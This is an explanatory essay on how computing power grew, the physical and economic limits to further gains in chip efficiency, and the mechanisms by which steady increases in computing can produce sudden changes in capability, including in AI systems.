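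Chipmakers also had to keep all those arithmetic units supplied with data. In the H100, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared piece of silicon. The many short, fast connections between them carry far more data than wires across a circuit board would. Engineers are now trying to increase data flow over longer distances too, and Kressel describes modules that replace copper links between chips with optical ones, which use less power.

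### What software gained on the same machine

For decades, programmers could write inefficient programs because next year's computer would run them faster. In his lecture, Leiserson measures how much computing power such programs leave unused. His example multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each, which takes 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, additions and multiplications. It runs on a rented server with 18 cores and a peak speed of 836 billion operations a second, which at full speed would finish in about a sixth of a second. A straightforward program in Python, a popular programming language, takes almost six hours.

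| Change | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Reorder the loops | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Let the compiler optimise | 55 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Use all 18 cores | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Work in small blocks | 1.7 | 1.7 | 12,000 |

Python is slow because a program called an interpreter decodes each statement every time it runs, and here the central statement runs 69 billion times. A C compiler translates the whole program into the processor's own instructions once, before the program runs. Java's speed falls in between because it interprets the program at first, then compiles the parts that run most often.

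The next gain comes without changing the arithmetic. The computer stores each matrix row by row, and the processor fetches memory in blocks of eight neighbouring numbers. The original program reads one of its matrices down the columns, so it uses one number from a block and then jumps 4,096 places to the next. Swapping two lines of the program makes it read along the rows and run 6.5 times faster. The worst possible order of the same lines is 17 times slower than the best.

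Working in small blocks exploits the same fact. The simple program reads or writes memory nearly 17 million times to compute one row of the answer, which has 4,096 entries. A program that computes a 64-by-64 square, also 4,096 entries, needs only about 530,000 reads and writes because it uses each number many times before discarding it.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) carried the example further in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They also used instructions that process several numbers at once and others specific to Intel's processors. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, moving from Python to C made the program 47 times as fast in this version, and the final program was 62,806 times as fast as the original.

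Not all software can be made 60,000 times faster. Matrix multiplication is close to an ideal case because it is regular and easy to divide, and the first version was about as slow as a sensible program can be. Specialists long ago optimised the matrix routines that AI researchers use, so an AI laboratory starts near the bottom of the table. One of the biggest steps, the 18-fold gain, came from using cores that had been idle, so it owes more to hardware than to software. Once a program reaches the machine's peak speed, only a better algorithm or a better machine can make it faster.

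Ordinary software has more room for improvement. Programmers often adapt a general tool to a narrow job, and the losses compound. If each layer of adaptation is 80% as efficient as a program written for the purpose, twenty layers leave the result nearly 100 times slower than it could be. Skilled people have to remove those layers one program at a time, whereas Dennard scaling sped up nearly every program at once. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, by Leiserson and others, predicts that future gains of this kind will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

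### Did any of this need new physics?

GPUs, matrix units, shorter number formats and better programs did not require new physics. They are changes in how people arrange circuits and calculations, and an engineer in 1975 could have understood all of them. It is harder to judge whether some advances in manufacturing required new physics.

By the early 2000s the insulator under a transistor's gate was only a few atoms thick, and electrons were passing through it by quantum tunnelling. Physicists had understood tunnelling since the 1920s, but chipmakers lacked a better material. In 2007 Intel began to replace silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound, which lets a thicker layer do the same job. Extreme ultraviolet light posed a similar problem. Physicists knew that a hot plasma would emit it, but making the light bright enough and the mirrors smooth enough to run a factory was hard. Both advances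 took years of research, much of it by physicists, into how to use known effects.

The clearest exception is in hard disks. In 1988 groups led by Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg discovered that the electrical resistance of certain very thin magnetic layers changes dramatically in a magnetic field. Within about ten years manufacturers were using this effect, called giant magnetoresistance, to read hard disks, which could then store far more data. The effect follows from quantum mechanics, but nobody had established it when the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, so it counts as new physics even under a fairly strict definition. The claim that computers improved without new physics is therefore slightly too broad, though it holds for processors, and the enormous growth figures measure operations per second. But training AI models on much of the internet's text also depends on cheap storage.

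If "new physics" included new materials and newly exploited effects as well as new laws, nearly every generation of chips would have needed it, and the term would stop being useful. The distinction matters because an industry can set a date for using a known effect and hire people to meet it, though the date may slip, but it can't plan around a law nobody has discovered. The history of supply voltage supports the narrower definition. Thermal leakage was a physical barrier to lowering the voltage further, and no discovery removed it. Engineers kept the voltage roughly constant and found other ways to get more computing done.

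### The rising effort behind each doubling

These gains required a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. If chip density keeps doubling every two years while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade to keep the same pace.

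Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the same work, fairly objects that a doubling today is not the same achievement as a doubling in 1971. It counts 25 doublings since then, so the latest one added about 32 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first. At a steady two years per doubling, the count would be nearer 22 and the ratio about four million. Either ratio is far larger than the 18-fold increase in researchers, so productivity measured by transistors added per researcher has soared.

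Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. The claim that computing power grows exponentially is about proportional growth, so the measure that Bloom and his co-authors use is the relevant one here. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings in density, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, and each doubling had still been 15% harder than the last, the same four decades would have produced about ten doublings instead of 21. Density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of about two-millionfold.

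The industry's earlier gains paid for the extra researchers. The National Research Council describes a loop in which buyers paid more for faster machines, larger sales brought costs down, and lower costs opened new markets. Chipmakers also used each generation of computers to design the next, since nobody could lay out a billion transistors by hand. Because everyone in the supply chain expected a doubling every two years, the makers of lenses, chemicals and design software all aimed for the same date.

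## How much further can known physics carry computing?

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and heat was the main reason clock speeds stopped rising around 2005. The number of operations a chip performs per joule is therefore a good measure of how much room computing has left. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.)

### The least energy for erasing a bit

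In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. To erase a stored bit, a machine must set it to a fixed state, say 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which reduces the bit's disorder. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to decrease, so the surroundings must absorb heat to make up the difference. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

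*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) reports that physicists have derived this limit from several different sets of assumptions and observed it in an experiment. Cooling helps little, because even at the temperature of liquid nitrogen the minimum energy falls by less than a factor of five, and the refrigerator also uses energy.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of the other three input pairs produced it.

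### The record so far

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years from the beginning of the computer age, a trend now known as Koomey's law. According to Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016), efficiency rose more than ten billion times between the mid-1940s and 2000. Progress then slowed, and in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, Koomey (2015) put the doubling time after 2000 at 2.7 years. At that rate, efficiency grows about 13-fold in a decade, compared with about 76-fold at the earlier rate.

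These figures are for processors running at full load. Typical laptops improved faster because engineers cut idle power use, but that doesn't help a chip that trains AI models continuously. AI chips have still improved faster than Koomey's later figure. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that their efficiency doubled every two years, which multiplies it by 32 in a decade.

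### How efficient could ordinary chips become?

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful public estimate of the least energy a CMOS chip could use for one operation on four-bit numbers. CMOS is the standard way of building logic from field-effect transistors. The estimate covers three places where energy turns into heat.

**Switching transistors** takes energy equal to Q, the energy of one switch, times n, the number of switches per operation. Q has to be well above the Landauer minimum because the bit must hold its value. Random heat can push a bit over an energy barrier, just as it lets current leak through a transistor that is off. For a barrier of height E, the chance is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At 10 kT it is about 1 in 22,000. Nvidia's H100,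 the leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, a barrier of 10 kT would allow hundreds of trillions of errors a second. A barrier of 60 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, would allow about one every three months. This simple estimate falls within the range that Ho and colleagues took from earlier studies, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

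To estimate n, they started with a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. It needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 to allow for a tighter design. Typically about a tenth of these switch at a time, so their minimum for n is 30. Real chips also need circuits to direct the work. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times what the bare multiplier needs. They therefore set the upper end of their range at 3,000.

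**Charging wires.** Each time a wire charges and discharges, it releases heat equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. The energy per operation is c × L × n × V², where c is the capacitance per metre, L the average wire length, n the number of wires charged (assumed equal to the number of switches) and V the supply voltage. Chipmakers have barely changed c since 2007, but L shrinks as transistors move closer together.

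The power a chip loses to leakage is its number of transistors times the leakage current of each times the voltage. With older flat transistors, which leak about 10 nanoamperes each, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste 520 watts at 0.65 volts. With fin-shaped transistors, it would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Because that is so small, Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final sum.

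| Quantity | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches and charged wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire, per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

If every quantity is at the geometric middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. But the quantities may not all end up in the middle, so Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many thousands of times. The central result was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

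The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplying circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues counted one 16-bit operation as 16 four-bit ones. On that basis, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the plausible range runs from about 40 to about 1,000 times.

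At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2039. The factor of five moves that date to 2034 or 2044. If progress slowed to Koomey's later pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, the central estimate would be 2044. These dates assume chips keep improving at the same rate until they reach the limit, but technologies usually slow down well before that.

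The voltage is probably the least reliable input, because the formula squares it and the low end of its range is far from current practice.

In theory, a transistor can switch at just 36 millivolts, but its current when on would then be only about four times its current when off, and correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. Other researchers cited by Ho and colleagues put the practical minimum at 0.2 or 0.5 volts. If the voltage stays at 0.6 volts and everything else ends up mid-range, an operation uses about 3.6 times as much energy, and the remaining room for improvement is closer to 60-fold than to 200-fold.

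### A chip from 2026

Three years of progress offer a rough check. Nvidia's Rubin chip draws between 1,800 and 2,300 watts depending on its setting, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*. Nvidia lists its peak speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with four-bit numbers. (The company also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵, but that speed depends on the chip skipping zeros in the data.)

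| | 16-bit operations per joule | Four-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | no four-bit format |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Central limit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Room left above Rubin | 130–170 times | 240–310 times |

In four-bit arithmetic, Rubin seems further from the limit than the older H100 because the conversion assumes that a four-bit operation uses a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one. If that were true, Rubin would be 16 times as fast with four-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but it is not quite nine times as fast. Dividing the four-bit limit by a chip's 16-bit efficiency, without converting, gives a gap of over 2,000 times, which greatly overstates the room for improvement.

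In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is at most 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, whereas three years of 40% annual gains would have made it 2.7 times as efficient. One chip isn't enough to refute a trend, and Nvidia used its new transistors for lower-precision arithmetic instead. Chu and colleagues explain that it doubled the width of the matrix units only for four-bit and eight-bit numbers. But the gains from lowering precision are nearly exhausted, since a format with fewer than four bits can represent at most eight values.

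### Beyond ordinary chips

The limit that Ho and colleagues estimated applies to only one way of building computers. They excluded optical and analogue machines, chips that calculate inside their memory, and circuits that recycle their energy. At their central estimate, one four-bit operation still uses as much energy as erasing about 70,000 bits at the Landauer minimum, so known physics allows computers to use far less energy than this limit.

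Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further the energy efficiency of computing can improve in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. They say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. For present chip technology, they use Ho and colleagues' estimate of about two orders of magnitude, so their figure is not independent evidence for it. For the Landauer limit, they reason that an operation on two eight-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out eight, so it must erase at least eight bits, or about ten if some intermediate steps are included. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about six and a half orders of magnitude above today's 10¹³, which they round down to six.

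Six orders of magnitude is probably too much to expect from any machine built from ordinary gates. By Demaine and colleagues' accounting, each of the 16 AND gates in the four-bit multiplier described above discards a bit, and that count leaves out the adders. Reliable switching takes away another one or two orders of magnitude.

Building more chips is a separate way to get more computing power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar panels on Earth could raise the total energy supply another 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output in space would add nine more. These energy limits don't account for whether anyone would pay for the panels, permit them or want the result.

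The nearer part of this range is more plausible. Chips 200 times as efficient, using 100 times as much electricity, would supply 20,000 times as much computing power. The training compute of leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, so this increase would cover only about six years of growth at that rate.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. Each of its steps would have to be reversible, meaning that the inputs can be reconstructed from the results. Replacing *a* with *a* + *b* while keeping *b* is reversible, because subtracting *b* brings back the old *a*. Replacing *a* with *b* is not reversible, because it erases the old *a*.

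The circuits must also recover the energy they store. An ordinary chip discharges its wires abruptly and loses nearly all the stored energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and recovers much of the energy, but runs more slowly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built complete adiabatic processors in the 1990s, and Demaine and colleagues report that AMD used a related technique in the clock circuits of its processors from 2012, cutting energy use by 24%.

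The main drawback of reversible computing is the extra memory it needs. A reversible program keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing any information. The extra memory is modest for some tasks but enormous for others. A standard method for finding the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map needs memory proportional to the square of the number of places, while the reversible version needs memory proportional to the cube. With 1,000 places, that is roughly a thousand times as much memory.

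Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* doubts that any of this will pay on Earth, because energy here is cheap, the designs would be more complicated, and no real circuit is perfectly reversible. Current costs support that view. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costs about $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so even a chip that used no energy would save less than a tenth of the total. If hardware became ten times cheaper, electricity would be half the total cost, and saving energy would matter more.

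### Money, power and memory

A chip factory may become too expensive to build long before chips reach any of these limits. Under a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Actual costs have grown more slowly, from about $14 billion for a large plant in 2015 to around $20 billion for a leading one in the early 2020s. Even so, only a company that expects to sell a vast number of chips can afford one.

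Electricity is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State. At full capacity, they would use close to 1% of the world's electricity, so part of the hundredfold growth that Davidson and colleagues allowed for has already happened. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electricity needed to run each quarter's new chips would still grow by about 80% a year.

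Since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months. Five more years at that rate would turn a one-gigawatt site into a 64-gigawatt one, twice the capacity of all the AI data centres in the world at the end of 2025. The growth will have to slow, though perhaps not soon. Several of Epoch's researchers argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports tightening bottlenecks but still projects that data centres' electricity consumption will double by 2030.

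Moving data may be the hardest limit of the three, because it matters more as arithmetic becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and that fetching a single bit from main memory uses about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as some 500 operations on it. Their estimate of the limit for arithmetic includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. If arithmetic reached that limit while memory stayed as it is, fetching one four-bit number would use as much energy as nearly 100,000 operations, and a program would have to reuse each number about that many times before arithmetic used more energy than fetching.

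Rubin shows how hard memory is to improve. It holds no more high-speed memory than its predecessor, the GB300. Nvidia aimed for a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes a second, but Chu and colleagues heard that suppliers were struggling to reach it, and Nvidia now lists 19.2 trillion. The obvious remedy is to do calculations where the data is stored. In *The physics of novel computation*, Perkowitz describes magnetic memory cells that can also perform logic. Researchers have demonstrated these on a small scale, but he warns that most such alternatives are at an early stage and may never be widely used.

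### Have people predicted the end too often?

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades. In 2000 the industry's own roadmap listed problems that had to be solved to make features 100 nanometres wide, due in 2005, and that had no known solution. Over the next two decades, transistor density rose about 300-fold.

Leakage is an even better example because the forecast rested on sound physics and a clear trend. As chip features shrank from 1,000 nanometres to 100, leakage grew from about 0.01% of the power used for switching to about 10%. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to become the largest use of power by the end of the decade. But engineers changed the shape of the transistor, and a 2014 study put leakage at less than 2% of a processor's energy.

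There are still good reasons to think today's limits will be harder to overcome than those people warned about in 2000. The earlier warnings were about the difficulty of making transistors smaller, which money and ingenuity could solve. Now, making transistors smaller no longer improves them much. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the distance between neighbouring gates would fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. Even if every other dimension shrank in proportion, density would rise by only 60% in about fifteen years, so further gains would have to come from stacking transistors, which still need power and are harder to cool when stacked.

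Splitting Infinity adds that the industry has already tried most of the alternatives. It twice considered and rejected X-rays for printing circuits, and none of the many rivals to the silicon transistor has displaced it. The essay predicts that progress will end in perhaps 30 years. The argument from past failures is weaker than the one from physics, because in 2011 a sceptic could have made the same argument against extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers later adopted.

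The false alarms are a reason to distrust any particular date, including 2039. But some of the warnings were right. Clock speeds stopped rising, and the doubling time for energy efficiency lengthened from 1.6 years to 2.7, so the false alarms give little reason to expect the old pace to return.

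## How can a steady increase produce something new?

A computer that runs a thousand times faster performs the same additions and multiplications as before, just more of them each second. This can lead to something new only if some increases in computing change the outcome very little and others change it a lot. This can happen in several well-understood ways, which differ in how sudden the change is and how early anyone could predict it.

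### Meeting a deadline

A calculation of W operations takes W/R seconds on a machine that performs R operations a second. If the answer is useless after D seconds, the machine has to reach W/D operations a second before the calculation is worth starting.

Suppose a flood forecast predicts a river's level 24 hours after the measurements it uses are taken. A computer that needs 48 hours to produce the forecast finishes a day after the water arrives. A computer twice as fast finishes just as the water arrives, so the town still gets no warning. The next doubling of speed gives 12 hours' warning, and the two after that give 18 and 21 hours. The benefit appears suddenly, and each later doubling adds less than the one before.

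These thresholds are easy to locate in advance. If a calculation now takes 100 days and has to finish in one, computing speed must double between six and seven times. At one doubling every two years, that takes about 13 years, unless the trend changes or somebody finds a better method.

A budget limits which calculations someone can run, much as a deadline does. Budgets vary, so as the price of a calculation falls, a government can afford it first, then a large company, then a student. Each goes from being unable to run the calculation to being able to, even though the total number of users may grow quite smoothly.

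### When one method overtakes another

Two methods for the same task can improve at different rates as they get more computing power. Suppose the error of an established method is 0.30·C^−0.05 and that of a newer one is C^−0.15, where C is computing power in multiples of a small starting amount. The established method starts with a much lower error, but its error falls more slowly. The errors are equal when C^0.10 = 1/0.30, which gives C = (1/0.30)¹⁰, or about 170,000.

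| Computing power, C | Error of established method | Error of newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 170,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 billion | 0.11 | 0.04 |

At the crossover, the newer method becomes the better choice and progress speeds up, even though neither method's error changes suddenly. Ten times as much computing power cuts the best available error by 11% before the crossover and by 29% after it. The change can also be qualitative if the newer method is more general. For example, a program that learns from examples can take on tasks for which nobody knows how to write rules.

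To predict the crossover, researchers have to measure both curves on small machines and extend them, so a small error in an exponent can shift the prediction a lot. If the newer method's exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the crossover would come at about C = 645,000, and if it were 0.16, at about C = 57,000. Someone also has to keep working on the newer method while it performs worse on every existing machine. At C = 1,000 it makes two-thirds more errors than the older one, and a laboratory that judged it on that result alone would drop it.

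### When every step must succeed

If a task has t steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then the chance of finishing is pᵗ. For a task of 100 steps, for example, that chance is about 0.00003 when p is 0.90, 0.37 when p is 0.99, and 0.90 when p is 0.999. Raising the success rate of each step by about ten percentage points therefore turns near-certain failure into probable success.

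Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of finishing it falls to s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. For an even chance of finishing, that is about 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. They argue that small gains on short tests can therefore hide large gains in the length of task that an AI model can complete.

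The change is less abrupt than the success rates suggest. A long chain of steps makes a task hard, but it doesn't by itself make success sudden. When errors are rare, the length of task with an even chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length, whatever the rate was before. For the 100-step task, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate falls from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 22. For a 10,000-step task, both error rates are a hundred times lower, but the factor between them is still about 22. If the error rate fell in proportion to C^−0.15, as errors did with the newer method above, a 22-fold reduction would take nearly a billion times as much computing power.

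The formula also assumes that the error rate never changes during a task and that nobody can repair a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a simple task. Each model received a list of common five-letter words paired with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

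The researchers then edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record did some harm. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Larger models without a reasoning stage had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

Researchers have disputed a similar assumption about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. If so, the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found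 that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), persuaded by an analysis in which the failure rate fell during a task for every model. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) replies that this type of data cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is then 50% for one-hour tasks and 41% for two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the two-hour figure would be 25%, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao's own test compares repeated attempts at the same task. In one release of the data, the results are evidence against a falling failure rate for the five leading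 models, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

This dispute matters most to people who need high reliability. Ord reports that two formulas fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

The same reasoning applies when a task needs many parts instead of many steps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* mentions a program that works only when complete, so adding a final loop makes its performance jump. The paper does not count this jump as emergence, because adding the last piece of a design does not reorganise the rest.

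### When each event causes another

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape or get absorbed, and others split further nuclei. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to k in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. If k is below one, the total number of fissions is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

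The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) teaches this formula to nuclear workers in a handbook on reactor theory. In its example, an outside source supplies 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor that is shut down. DOE calculates that the level settles at 250, or 2.5 times the source, when k is 0.6, and at 71.4 times the source when k is 0.986. The output keeps growing faster as k approaches one, reaching 100 times the source at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999.

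At k = 1 and above, the sum has no limit. A single fission has on average 0.00004 descendants in the thousandth generation if k is 0.99, and about 21,000 if k is 1.01. Below one, the reaction dies out when the outside source is removed, and above one it sustains itself and grows. This difference in kind doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. In practice the growth stops when the fuel heats up, expands or runs out.

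A chain reaction can cross the threshold without exploding. At k = 1.001, it takes about 700 generations to double. That is more than a minute if a generation lasts a tenth of a second, which leaves time to respond, but less than a tenth of a second if a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. Reactors are controllable because a small share of their neutrons appears after a delay, which makes the average generation much longer.

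Operators can also estimate the threshold before they reach it. The handbook teaches trainees to do this with a graph of 1/M, where M is the factor by which the reactor multiplies its source. Since M = 1/(1 − k), 1/M equals 1 − k, which falls to zero at the threshold. Suppose a reactor multiplies its source by 2.5 with six bundles of fuel and by 5 with eight. The values of 1/M are 0.4 and 0.2, and a straight line through them reaches zero at ten bundles. The real line may bend, so operators add fuel in small amounts and measure again each time.

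In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile too small to sustain a chain reaction, so the disturbance soon dies away. He asked whether a mind or machine could also exceed a critical size, so that one idea would set off more and more. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same comparison to argue that smooth progress in AI does not guarantee smooth results. It adds that human brains have much the same layout as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times larger.

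The comparison shows that such a threshold is possible, but it provides little evidence about whether AI is near one. Physicists know what k stands for in a reactor and can measure it. The obvious counterpart in AI is systems that help build better AI systems, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how much each improvement contributes to the next. According to the website itself, nobody knows where the thresholds are. Its evidence from brains is even weaker because it rests on a single case with several possible explanations, including language.

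### When separate parts connect

If you join random pairs from a large set of points, one link at a time, only small clusters form at first. In *The Giant Component*, Spencer describes a typical computer run with a million points. The largest cluster contained 168 points after 400,000 links and 309,433 points after 600,000.

The change begins when the average number of links per point, c, passes one. Each link has two ends, so a million points reach that average at 500,000 links. If you start at one point and follow its links outwards, each point you reach leads to about c new ones, just as each fission causes k more. When c is below one, a point's cluster therefore has about 1/(1 − c) points on average, or five when c is 0.8. When c is above one, the search may continue until it starts to run out of new points.

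A similar argument gives the size of the giant cluster. Let y be the share of all points that belong to it. A point is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads there, which has a probability of e^(−cy), so 1 − y = e^(−cy). This makes y about 18% when c is 1.1, 31% when it is 1.2 and 80% when it is 2. The giant cluster grows quickly but continuously from zero.

The change is sharper in larger networks. Spencer explains that the transition happens over a range of c around 1, and that the width of this range is proportional to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of points. That is roughly 10% for a thousand points, 1% for a million and 0.1% for a billion. In his run with 100,000 points, the two largest clusters had about 2,500 and 1,850 points after 52,150 links. About 1,100 links later, they had merged with others into a cluster of about 9,070 points, and the next largest had only 470.

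A network also has many thresholds, depending on what one wants from it. Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, worked out where various structures first become likely. For a million points, their formulas give these values, of which the first two and the last are only orders of magnitude:

| Structure | Number of links |
|---|---|
| Two links that share a point | 1,000 |
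| Four points joined by three links | 10,000 |
| A giant cluster | 500,000 |
| A single cluster containing every point | 6.9 million |
| Four points that are all linked to one another | 100 million |

Some of these thresholds are much sharper than others. The chance that all million points form one cluster rises from 10% to 90% as the number of links grows by 24%, from about 6.5 million to 8 million. The same rise in the chance that at least two links share a point takes nearly a fivefold increase, from roughly 230 links to 1,070. Erdős and Rényi defined ordinary and sharp thresholds separately because of this difference.

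They suggested that their model might roughly describe railways, roads or electrical networks, but added that a realistic version would need better rules than joining points at random. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets out a model in which the points are rules or concepts that an AI system has learned, and two points are linked if the system can combine them. An ability appears when enough points form one connected part.

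*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) tested this on a small language model that learned an artificial language. The model suddenly became able to do tasks such as unscrambling sentences around the points in training when it learned the language's grammar and its rules about which words go together. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a language model. But the sudden change came during the training of a small model, and the paper leaves open whether the theory can predict new abilities in large ones.

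### Where more is only more

For many problems, even an enormous increase in computing power makes little difference, because the computation needed to solve them grows so steeply with their size.

| Cost of a problem of size n | What a thousandfold gain in computing power buys |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | A problem 1,000 times larger |
| Proportional to n² | A problem 32 times larger |
| Proportional to n³ | A problem 10 times larger |
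| Proportional to 2ⁿ | 10 more units of size |
| Proportional to 35ⁿ | 1.9 more units of size |

Some tasks take twice as long with each added item, such as finding the best selection from a set of items by checking every possible combination. Suppose a computer checks a trillion combinations a second. It takes about 19 minutes for 50 items, 13 days for 60 and 40 billion years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster can do 60 items in 19 minutes, but would still take 40 million years for 100. The two-trillionfold rise in speed that Nordhaus measured between 1850 and 2006 would add only 41 items to the number a computer can handle in the same time.

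The last row of the table describes a simple chess program. If a position allows about 35 moves, looking one half-move (one move by one player) further ahead means examining 35 times as many positions. A thousandfold gain in computing power therefore lets the program look slightly less than two half-moves further ahead.

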